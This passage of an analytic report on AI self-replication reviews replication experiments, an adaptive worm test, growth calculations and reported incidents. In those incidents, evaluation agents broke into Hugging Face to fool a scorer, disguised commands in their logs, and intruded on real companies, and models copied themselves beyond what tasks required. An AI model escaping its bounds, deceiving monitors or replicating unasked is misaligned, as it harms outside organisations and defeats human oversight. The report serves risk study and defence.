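The larger Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 19% of runs. The open-weight models split the job between two agents because the whole job would have overfilled their context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The first agent broke in and then started a second, with an empty context, to do the copying. The larger Qwen gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs but started the second agent in only 15. Runs that failed after the handover usually did so because the context overfilled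 or the transfer ran out of time. A better harness could probably prevent some of these failures, since Air and colleagues had neither tuned their harnesses nor trained any model for the task.

Counting refused runs lowers the success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72% of all runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 27%. The rates that exclude refusals are the better measure of capability. For an open-weight model, they are also closer to what someone determined to launch it would get after training the refusals away.

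Air and colleagues tested whether a replica could make another replica. They rented four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second, copied itself there and passed on its instructions. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. Each break-in required finding a different flaw. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last replica was still working and able to continue.

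That run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would work. In a separate series with the larger Qwen, the researchers restarted each hop from a saved copy of an earlier success. The model completed the first hop in 19% of runs, the second in 9% and the third in 6%, again excluding refusals. Multiplied together, those rates suggest that about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three hops without a retry, compared with more than half at 81% per hop.

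The targets were much easier to attack than a well-run company's servers. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated attempts. Each also kept its login details where the flaw would expose them, which Air and colleagues say real websites rarely do. The near-perfect scores at the top of the table would fall against defended machines, but these experiments don't show how far. Anthropic also removed some security steps from its later tests on small devices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

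The 81% result is for Opus 4.6 installing the larger Qwen model, not copying itself. To copy itself, Opus would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, and the experiment did not test whether it could. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and they did so on a person's instructions.

### Keeping the copy running

In both the Fudan and Palisade studies, a replica meets the standard if it answers one request. To keep running on its own, it would also have to restart after a crash, keep its access when someone changes a password, find another machine if it loses its current one, and keep paying for any hardware it rents.

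AISI found in 2025 that persistence was among the hardest parts. Models struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch. In the later tests, they were strong at obtaining money and computing power but still weak at persisting and at replicating onto new hardware. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark of self-replication, also found significant obstacles to persistence. Models lost track of earlier information and made poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

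Newer models handle long tasks much better, so these weaknesses have probably shrunk, but the end-to-end experiments were too short to show it. Pan and colleagues allowed their larger models two hours per trial, and Air and colleagues ended their chain in under three hours. A copy left alone for a month would have to cope with software updates, broken connections and an owner who notices that the machine has slowed down.

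## Whether models copy themselves or leave their bounds unasked

Evidence that models would copy themselves unasked is harder to interpret than evidence that they can. Researchers usually have to build a situation that makes copying likely in order to observe it, and the more the situation encourages copying, the less they learn about ordinary use. A model that copies itself after reading about its own replacement, with easy access to its weights and a spare server, has shown less initiative than one that does so during a bookkeeping task.

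### Staged tests

In 2024 Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's model o1 a goal and let it find memos saying it would soon be replaced. The researchers also gave it access to files that appeared to be its own weights and to another server where it could copy them. o1 tried to copy the files in only 2% of runs, and no copy could have run because the files were fake. The test is weak evidence about how models behave in ordinary work, and o1 is now several generations old.

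In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models in a more routine setting. They put each model in charge of an online service that ran on a cluster, a group of machines that one program manages together. The agent was part of the service, so adding capacity meant adding copies of the agent. In one task, requests piled up and the agent had to bring response times back to normal. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available.

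The instructions called for "appropriate measures" and did not mention copying. Each model had ten trials at each task, and the researchers counted the trials in which it made more copies than the task needed. The same laboratory ran an earlier experiment of this kind for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also without asking for copies. The table gives the results for six of the 21 models.

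| Model | Overloaded service: made a copy | Overloaded service: made too many | Shrinking service: made a copy | Shrinking service: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

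More than half of the 21 models showed what Zhang and colleagues consider a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. They argue that the ability to copy is not dangerous by itself, and the results from the overloaded service support this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves in every trial, but over the ten trials Claude made just the 20 copies needed, while Qwen made 66. When the service was shrinking, however, Claude made too many copies in nine trials and Qwen in none, so a model's behavior in one situation does not reliably predict its behavior in another.

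None of this comes close to escape. A human administrator would also add copies to an overloaded service, so copying was almost part of the task, and only the copies beyond what the service needed were the model's own initiative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models may have kept copying because they weren't sure they had solved the problem, which would be poor judgment more than bad intent. The Claude and GPT models also ran on their developers' servers throughout, so their agents copied the service around the model and not its weights.

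The shrinking service test comes closer to the real worry, that a model will copy itself without being asked. To succeed fully, an agent had to set up a separate deployment that the shutdown process didn't control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven out of ten trials, but it was following an instruction to keep the service running.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the overload task with a rule against using the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials, and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, did so in nine. When the researchers added a warning that failure would mean shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials. They interpret this increase as a sign that a threat to a model's survival can lead it to break a rule, but one extra trial in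 ten could easily be chance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during a hacking test called ExploitGym, but nobody staged it. To pass a task, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol and to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. Each model ran as a large number of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart from one another. The test's creators suspected that some tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

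Agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave one another notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, gained administrator access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

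METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked and then fool it. They believed that this scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. Early accounts, such as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, had held that the models broke in to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of meeting on the message board. The version of the test that OpenAI ran did not check transcripts in this way, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the attack did nothing for the agents' scores.

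METR's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their counts are approximate. Their account of the motive is better supported, because the agents in the transcripts stated it explicitly in their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

Many agents also recognised that they were out of bounds. One held back because it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead when another agent posted the word GO. A small minority refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

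OpenAI found that training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied that into its answer and received a reward. Agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Test conditions also mattered, since the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for its public products. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omitted the agents' prompt, which would help outsiders judge how far the instructions invited an attack.

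OpenAI noticed something wrong on July 19, eleven days after the agents reached the internet and about a week after the break-in. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack, and OpenAI had contacted it as a worried customer. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

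The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, it said it had paused a different unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### The intrusions by Claude models

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. In every case, Claude was looking for a flag that the testers had hidden in a made-up company's network. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, had left the internet open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything.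 The fourth incident, from January, had the same cause.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional one's name and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
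| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion.

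Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the research model that had originally stopped, it usually kept attacking, so its good behaviour the first time may have been luck.

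The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the testers, arguing that frontier models aren't escaping and that the real pattern is companies' poor control over the places where they remove safeguards. Poor control explains how the models got the opportunity, but not why they used it as they did. The restarted runs are fairly good evidence that the models' own tendencies mattered.

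Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how willing the models were, because it depends on how often a test happened to leave the internet open. When Anthropic simulated the situation with a task that could not be solved within its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

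OpenAI disclosed that the same kind of misconfiguration in a test by Irregular had let its models onto the public internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 had internet access by design in a test by AISI but still took actions that nobody had authorised.

All these models had an assigned task, usually hacking, and most ran without the usual safeguards. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a model will sometimes go well beyond its permissions to finish a job, but much weaker evidence about models doing ordinary work. They include no example of a model copying itself. The Hugging Face attackers installed a small remote-control program on many machines, and Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems, but neither the program nor the package contained a model.

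### Whether any weights left

No company has disclosed that a model's weights left its control in any of these incidents. Anthropic rules this out for the three incidents it first reported, saying that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape, and that the tests ran on machines with no access to the company's sensitive systems. OpenAI says it locked down the research model's weights by July 23 and later moved them to restricted storage, but does not say whether a copy had already left. Critics have asked the company to show that none did.

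The weights probably stayed where they were. An agent normally runs its commands on a separate machine from those that hold the model, which companies guard much more closely. An agent that takes over its test machine would therefore still have to get into the guarded machines to reach its own weights. The file would also be very large, and taking it would not have helped the agents pass their test.

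But OpenAI's monitoring missed a lot that month. By July 19, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of the agents belonged to another unreleased model and got in with keys that earlier agents had left behind. The Next Web reports that researchers have since linked OpenAI's agents to at least ten sites that the company hadn't disclosed.

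The transcripts are not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of those METR examined, agents had disguised some commands, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. METR saw only small trials of this trick, and setting it up left traces, but METR could not rule out larger uses. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered results in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the two are describing different logs.

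METR can't settle the question, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings, but has not said whether that work covered the weights. It looks unlikely from the evidence so far that the weights left. OpenAI could make that case much stronger by publishing what its network records show about traffic from the machines that store the model.

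An agent could also escape without copying its weights, by running its harness on an outside machine and calling the developer's service with stolen login details. The developer could cut off this access, but would first have to notice it.

### Why copying could serve almost any goal

Besides keeping an agent's task going, copies can give it more computing power and let it work on several things at once, which would help with almost any task. An agent assigned to cure a disease and one assigned to win at online poker have very different goals, but both could benefit from a thousand copies. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because different goals converge on the same intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues (2025) on how models trained by trial and error might arrive at self-replication in this way.

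Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved as the argument predicts. OpenAI observed that they stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, login details and information because these might be useful to the group. They had little need to copy themselves, since OpenAI had already launched plenty of agents running on the same model.

The agents also showed little sign of self-preservation. METR found agents volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the others. Agents that copied themselves in this way would do so because it was useful, and might give up one copy as readily as they made another.

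Replication can also be useful against a rival. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents that shared a task deployed self-copying code against each other. This is an example of agents using replication as a tool, although such code is much easier to spread than a model because it is small and needs no special hardware.

The argument shows only that copying could help an agent, and an agent might still not choose it. Copying takes time, may fail and can attract attention, so it makes little sense for a task that takes an hour. An agent may also have learned in training to respect limits on its actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected such a limit when Zhang and colleagues forbade it to use the cluster's resources. Even an agent that chose to copy itself might have little success. METR found in May 2026 that AI companies' own agents could start an unauthorised deployment but probably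 couldn't sustain one.

Sceptics explain the staged results differently. Models learn from human writing, including decades of stories in which an AI escapes after discovering that people are about to switch it off. A model that finds memos about its replacement next to an unguarded copy of its weights may simply be continuing a familiar plot. If so, o1's 2% measures how often it followed that plot, and the result may not carry over to situations that don't resemble such a story.

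This fits the o1 test well but the Hugging Face attack less well. Willison (2026) compares the attack to science fiction in the title of *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, but few stories are about an AI that breaks into a company to find out how an exam is marked. OpenAI also traced much of the behaviour to things it had rewarded in training.

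The experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough comparison of two explanations for self-copying. If models copy themselves because it is useful, they should do so even when nothing threatens them, but if they are imitating stories, they should do so mainly when threatened. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies only when the service was being shut down around it, and Qwen2.5-72B only when it wasn't, so the results favour neither explanation.

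To prevent this behavior, a developer who believes the imitation account would change the text the model is trained on, while one who believes the usefulness account would change what training rewards.

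## How fast a population of copies could grow

One copy on one machine can do only limited harm, so it matters a great deal how quickly one copy could become thousands. This depends on how often each copy makes another and how often copies disappear. Biologists use the same arithmetic for bacteria and the early stages of an epidemic.

### The growth equation

Let b be the average number of new copies that each copy makes in a day. Let d be the daily rate at which copies disappear, because someone deletes them, their machine shuts down for good or their software crashes and doesn't restart. If a population starts with N₀ copies and both rates stay constant, the expected number after t days is:

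N(t) = N₀ e^((b − d)t)

Here e is about 2.718. The population doubles every ln 2 / (b − d) days, where ln 2 is about 0.693. It shrinks if d is larger than b.

If each copy makes a new one about every three days (b = 0.35) and lasts ten days on average (d = 0.10), the population grows at a net rate of 0.25 per day and doubles about every 2.8 days. These rates are only examples, since nobody has measured either one outside a laboratory. The table keeps b at 0.35 and changes only the removal rate.

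| Removal rate (d) | Average life of a copy | What the population does | Ten copies become, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 days | Doubles every 2.8 days | About 18,000 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 days | Doubles every 14 days | About 45 |
| 0.35 | 2.9 days | Stays level on average | 10 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 days | Halves every 14 days | About 2 |

Raising the removal rate from 0.10 to 0.30 leaves the population 400 times smaller after a month than it would otherwise be, though still growing. Defenders can eliminate the population without catching every copy at once, as long as they keep removing copies faster than new ones appear. If they slow down too early, the remaining copies start to multiply again.

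The ratio b/d is the average number of copies that each copy makes before it disappears, which is 3.5 in the first row. The equivalent figure for a disease is its reproduction number, and an outbreak grows only while that number is above one.

### Whether the first copies survive

The equation gives an average, which is a poor guide when there are only one or two copies. A lone copy might disappear before it has made another, and then the population is gone even though b is well above d.

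The chance of this is easy to work out. Call it q. The next thing to happen to a lone copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the making of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). With the example rates, these are 22% and 78%. Once there are two copies, the population dies out only if both lines of descent do, which has probability q². So:

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

When b is larger than d, the applicable solution is q = d/b. With the example rates, a single copy's line dies out with probability 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. A population that starts with ten copies dies out only if all ten lines fail, which has probability (d/b)^10, or about one in 276,000.

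Even if defenders raise the removal rate to 0.30, where the population barely grows, ten copies die out only 21% of the time, compared with 86% for one. So the first few days matter a great deal. One failed escape is also weak evidence about the next, since more than a quarter of single copies would die out by chance under conditions that favour rapid growth.

The figure for ten copies assumes that their fates are independent. Real copies run the same software and may share a weakness, so one bug or security update could remove all ten. The chance of extinction is therefore probably much higher than one in 276,000, though still lower than for a single copy.

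### What determines the copying rate

An agent's copying rate is roughly its daily attempts multiplied by its success rate. In Palisade Research's experiment, a chain of three successful hops took under three hours, or about 54 minutes each. Palisade's online simulator extends this to a strong model with unlimited vulnerable targets and no opposition, and projects about 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. The population would have to double every 53 minutes, which in effect assumes that every copy replicates at about the pace of that chain. The projection is an upper bound because real targets are limited and defended.

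The larger Qwen model in the same study succeeded much less often. With a single try at each hop, it would finish the chain only about once in 1,000 attempts. But an agent that fails can often try again, and the table shows the effect of ten tries at each hop.

| Hop | Chance of success in one try | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 88% |
| Second | 9% | 61% |
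| Third | 6% | 46% |
| All three | 0.1% | 25% |

For example, the chance that the first hop succeeds is 1 − 0.81^10, because the agent fails only if all ten tries fail. Retries make the whole chain about 240 times as likely to succeed.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. That is reasonable if the agent fails through carelessness, such as mistyping a command, but not if it fails because it doesn't understand the target's flaw. A success rate of 19% could even mean that the agent always succeeds against 19% of machines and never against the rest, in which case ten tries are no better than one. Failed attempts can also alert whoever runs the machine. The true figure for the chain probably lies between 0.1% and 25%.

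Retries would also take time, about 27 hours for thirty of them if each took as long as one of the successful hops. Completing a chain is easier than sustaining a growing population, in which each copy must on average make more than one other before it disappears. At a success rate of 6%, an agent needs about 17 tries for each new copy, so the population grows only if a typical copy survives for more than 17 tries.

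### An adaptive worm on a test network

Palisade tested a single line of copies, but in June 2026 Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* what happened when every copy could make more. They built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and isolated it from the internet. Each machine had at least one security weakness of a kind common in real companies. They released one agent, left it alone for seven days and repeated the experiment 15 times.

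The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers did not train the model further and put most of their work into the harness, which divided each attack into phases, kept notes on every target and supplied guidance suited to the situation. The copies shared any passwords they found, and each reserved its next target so that no two would attack the same machine.

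The agent and its copies took full control of 23.1 machines per run, on average, and installed a new copy on 20.4 (62% of the network). Copying continued for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven.

Across all 15 runs, 306 of 954 attempts to take over a machine (32%) ended with a new copy. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives a figure of about 37%. Most failures came during the break-in, usually because the agent had chosen a sensible method but written faulty code. Once it had full control of a machine, it installed a copy 88% of the time, using ready-made installation tools that the researchers had added after earlier versions kept making mistakes.

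Only 32% of attempts succeeded, but the copies reached 62% of the machines because they kept retrying after failed attempts. This is fairly good evidence that retries help in practice. However, some machines were consistently harder to reach than others, so chance doesn't explain all the failures.

The number of captured machines rose roughly linearly, not exponentially, then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. Exponential growth from one copy to 21 in a week would have added about half of the copies in the last day and a half. The small size of the network probably explains much of the difference, because twenty copies can't work twenty times as fast as one when only a dozen targets are left. For the same reason, the experiment can't provide a doubling time for the open internet, where an agent might have many more targets but would also have to search for them.

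Most of the copies were also incomplete. Only five of the 33 machines were classed as having a suitable graphics processor. On the other 28, the agent installed only its harness, which sent requests to a model running elsewhere. If a replica must include both the model and the harness, no run could have produced more than five.

Even those five did not load the model during the main runs. The researchers had 30 graphics processors for the whole project, so they ran the model on a shared pool and tested its installation separately. Installation succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues caution that this setup may have made the spread faster than an attacker with a single processor could manage.

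None of the machines had antivirus software, an active firewall or anyone watching for intruders. In a real network, the vulnerable machines would be scattered among well-protected ones. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the agent hide, and they used a model that was already weaker than the best models of its size.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given published information about these flaws, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm relies on flaws its author chose in advance, so it runs out of targets as owners fix them. An agent that can read about new flaws could gain new targets every week. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures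 soon.

Ordinary worms can still spread faster than AI agents. Guan and colleagues note that in 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. It was a small program that did the same thing to every machine. An AI agent takes time to work out what to do on each machine, but it can enter a wider variety of them.

### Copying onto household devices

Few machines have an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, but many homes have a cheap device that connects to the internet. Zhou and Freeman tested whether such devices could support a spreading population of copies. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 and have four gigabytes of memory each. Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, was too large for any single box, so they divided it among them.

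In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that the model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, it would take about three days to write 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. An agent may need to write a great deal while it investigates an unfamiliar machine.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a separate experiment that tested spreading across a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and was the only open-weight model to complete every step. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

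GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that could manage the spread, is far too large for a TV box. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the model that the agents had to install. Models small enough to run on the devices made too many mistakes to finish. A population that runs entirely on household devices therefore needs a small model that can also manage the spread.

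#### How copies could learn from earlier ones

In another test, copies of a small model, which Red Code identifies as Qwen3.5-9B, left notes for later copies about what had worked. The share of successful set-ups rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Red Code also reports that advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, made no measurable difference, so notes from copies that had tried the task were apparently more useful than general ability.

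Passing on notes could speed up growth by more than the rise in the success rate suggests. If the number of attempts stays the same, a rise from 45% to 84% would increase the copying rate in the earlier example from 0.35 to about 0.65. With the removal rate still at 0.10, the doubling time would fall from 2.8 days to less than 1.3. The gain would be smaller if the notes applied only to familiar devices, or if copies passed on mistakes along with good advice.

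#### The estimated doubling time

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population on such devices would double every few days. Red Code reports that set-up would take 28–51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours with Gemma 4. The table uses these figures as the time one copy needs to make another. The third column assumes that nobody removes copies and that suitable devices never run out.

| Model | Time to make a copy | One copy becomes, after 30 days | Growth stops if copies last less than |
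|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, fastest | 28 hours | 55 million | 1.7 days |
| Qwen3.5-9B, slowest | 51 hours | 18,000 | 3.1 days |
| Gemma 4, fastest | 71 hours | 1,100 | 4.3 days |
| Gemma 4, slowest | 150 hours | 28 | 9 days |

The estimated population after a month ranges from 28 copies to 55 million, which is too wide to be very useful. The last column is more informative. At the slowest rate, defenders have nine days on average to find and remove each copy. That seems achievable on a company's network but much less likely in a home, where the owner of a TV box may never check what it is running.

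#### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejects the study's conclusion. As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' testing software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password or login. He argued that the study did not achieve what its headline claimed, even though the researchers had set it up to succeed.

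The objection about passwords is the most damaging to any estimate of speed. An agent that can enter every machine it finds will spread faster than one that must break in, so Zhou and Freeman describe the results as an upper bound. The assumption isn't absurd, because some cheap devices are badly protected, but the study doesn't measure how many an agent could enter.

The instructions matter less here, because anyone who launched a worm would give it similar ones. The testing software that launched the first agent also matters little, unless it also helped later copies.

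Kurtzer is also right that nobody in the study produced a small model that spread by itself across real household devices. Zhou and Freeman agree, writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their headline claim is only that models "may be capable" of replicating without a data centre, a prediction based on separate tests of the parts.

#### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. As of early December, this has not yet been confirmed. In October, models of this size could do many of the individual tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

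Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion limit, had already copied itself along Palisade's chain of three hops in May. It ran on rented data-centre processors much faster than a TV box, and one successful chain doesn't establish reliability. But the result makes the forecast more believable because it suggests that a model of this size can handle all the steps when it has enough computing power.

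Even if the forecast comes true, it covers only performance in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect that small models able to spread with their own weights "may be possible soon after", but they give no date.

### What limits the growth

Every exponential curve eventually flattens, because the copies run out of something they need. A small change to the growth equation shows how. Suppose that there are K suitable machines and that agents choose their targets at random. When half the machines already hold a copy, half of all attempts are wasted. In general, the population makes bN(1 − N/K) new copies a day instead of bN, and it levels off when this equals the number removed, at:

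K(1 − d/b)

With the example rates of 0.35 and 0.10, copies would occupy about 71% of the suitable machines. The population would level off at about 7,100 if there are 10,000 such machines, or 7.1 million if there are 10 million.

The number of machines has much less effect on the timing. Starting from ten copies, the population reaches half its final size after about 26 days in the first case and 54 in the second. Defenders get only four more weeks when there are a thousand times as many machines, because a population grows about a thousandfold in ten doublings. The calculation assumes that a machine is as vulnerable after someone deletes a copy as it was before. If owners also fix the weakness, K falls and so does the final population.

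A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects agents to almost immediately fill any niche that can support them. The post is about agents that copy their personality and instructions but not a model's weights. The prediction makes sense for these agents because their copies are tiny and easy to make. A population that also has to move and run the weights would probably fill its niche more slowly.

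#### Memory

The value of K depends mostly on the size of the model. The largest open-weight models need a rack of expensive processors, but the model that Guan and colleagues used needs only one processor. They note that millions of processors in the same classes have shipped over the past four years. If one in a thousand of these were reachable and poorly protected, the population could reach the thousands but not the millions.

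There are far more small devices, but the models that fit on them are much less capable. The inexpensive four-gigabyte computer that controls some of the lights in Saxton's home could run only a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, compressed to 768 megabytes. When Saxton gave the model a list of three devices it was allowed to control, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and doesn't exist. A model that makes such mistakes is very unlikely to break into a computer.

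Splitting a larger model across several devices solves the memory problem, but the model runs slowly because the devices must exchange data for every token. Each replica also needs many machines. If a replica needs 15 TV boxes, a million vulnerable boxes could hold at most about 67,000 replicas. A replica may also stop working when one of its boxes loses power, unless it has spare boxes.

Most of the copies in Guan and colleagues' experiment were harnesses without a model, which can run almost anywhere. But they all depend on machines that hold the model. As the copies multiply, their requests queue up and each copy works more slowly, so a shortage of suitable processors eventually limits them too.

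Better small models would ease all these limits at once. If a model that fits on an ordinary laptop became as good at spreading as GLM-5.2, K would rise sharply even if the world's hardware stayed the same.

#### Bandwidth

A small model's file takes little time to move. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a nine-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, which a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second could send in 30 minutes. That is 1–2% of the 28–51 hours that Red Code gives for the set-up.

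Connection speed matters more for larger models. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model would take 13 hours to send over the same connection, so each copy could make at most about two others a day, however skilled it was. On a server with a fast connection, the limit would be about 90 a day, too high to matter much. New copies could also download an open-weight model from a public website, avoiding the sender's slow connection, but the website's operator could block these downloads if it could tell them from ordinary ones.

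#### Money for rented machines

An agent that rents machines doesn't need to break into any, but it has to pay for them. A chip suitable for the smaller Qwen models costs $1–2 an hour, so one copy costs $24–48 a day. The cost rises in proportion to the number of copies, so a thousand cost $24,000–48,000 a day.

For the population to grow without a human sponsor, each copy would have to earn more than its rent. Suppose rent is $36 a day. A copy that earns $50 a day can save the first day's rent for another copy in less than three days. At $40 a day it needs nine days, and at $35 it can't keep itself running. Earnings per copy would probably fall as the population grew, since thousands of identical copies would be competing for the same online work or trying the same frauds.

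Stolen machines remove this limit. Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims pay for the hardware and electricity. But a copy on a stolen machine may not last as long, because the owner will want to remove it as soon as they find it, while a cloud company will usually keep a paying customer until something looks wrong.

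## Why copies are hard to remove once they have spread

The removal rate in the growth equation depends on people noticing a copy, working out what it is, finding the other machines that have one, getting the authority to act on them, deleting the copies and stopping new ones from getting in. Cleaning up an ordinary worm takes the same steps, but several of them are harder when the program can change its methods and needs nobody to run it. AISI warns that the risks of autonomous replication "may be especially difficult to reverse".

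### Noticing and identifying the copies

A replicating agent leaves traces such as large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, new model servers and network scanning, according to Air and colleagues. But their agents moved the weights in four different ways and set up each replica differently, so defenders could not have searched for one fixed pattern. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report they cite by the security firm Mandiant.

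The comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because the copying time comes from easy targets in a test and the detection time comes from real companies, but ten days is still slow. If people find half of all copies within ten days, keep finding the rest at the same daily rate and delete each one at once, a copy lasts about 14 days on average. The population grows if a typical copy makes more than one other in that time. Copies on household devices would each make two, even at the slowest estimated speed.

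The worm that Guan and colleagues built had no features to hide it and was fairly easy to spot. It opened unusual network connections, added its own login keys to the machines it entered and repeatedly used the same stolen passwords. They warn that a future attacker could have the same kind of model clean up its traces or imitate normal traffic.

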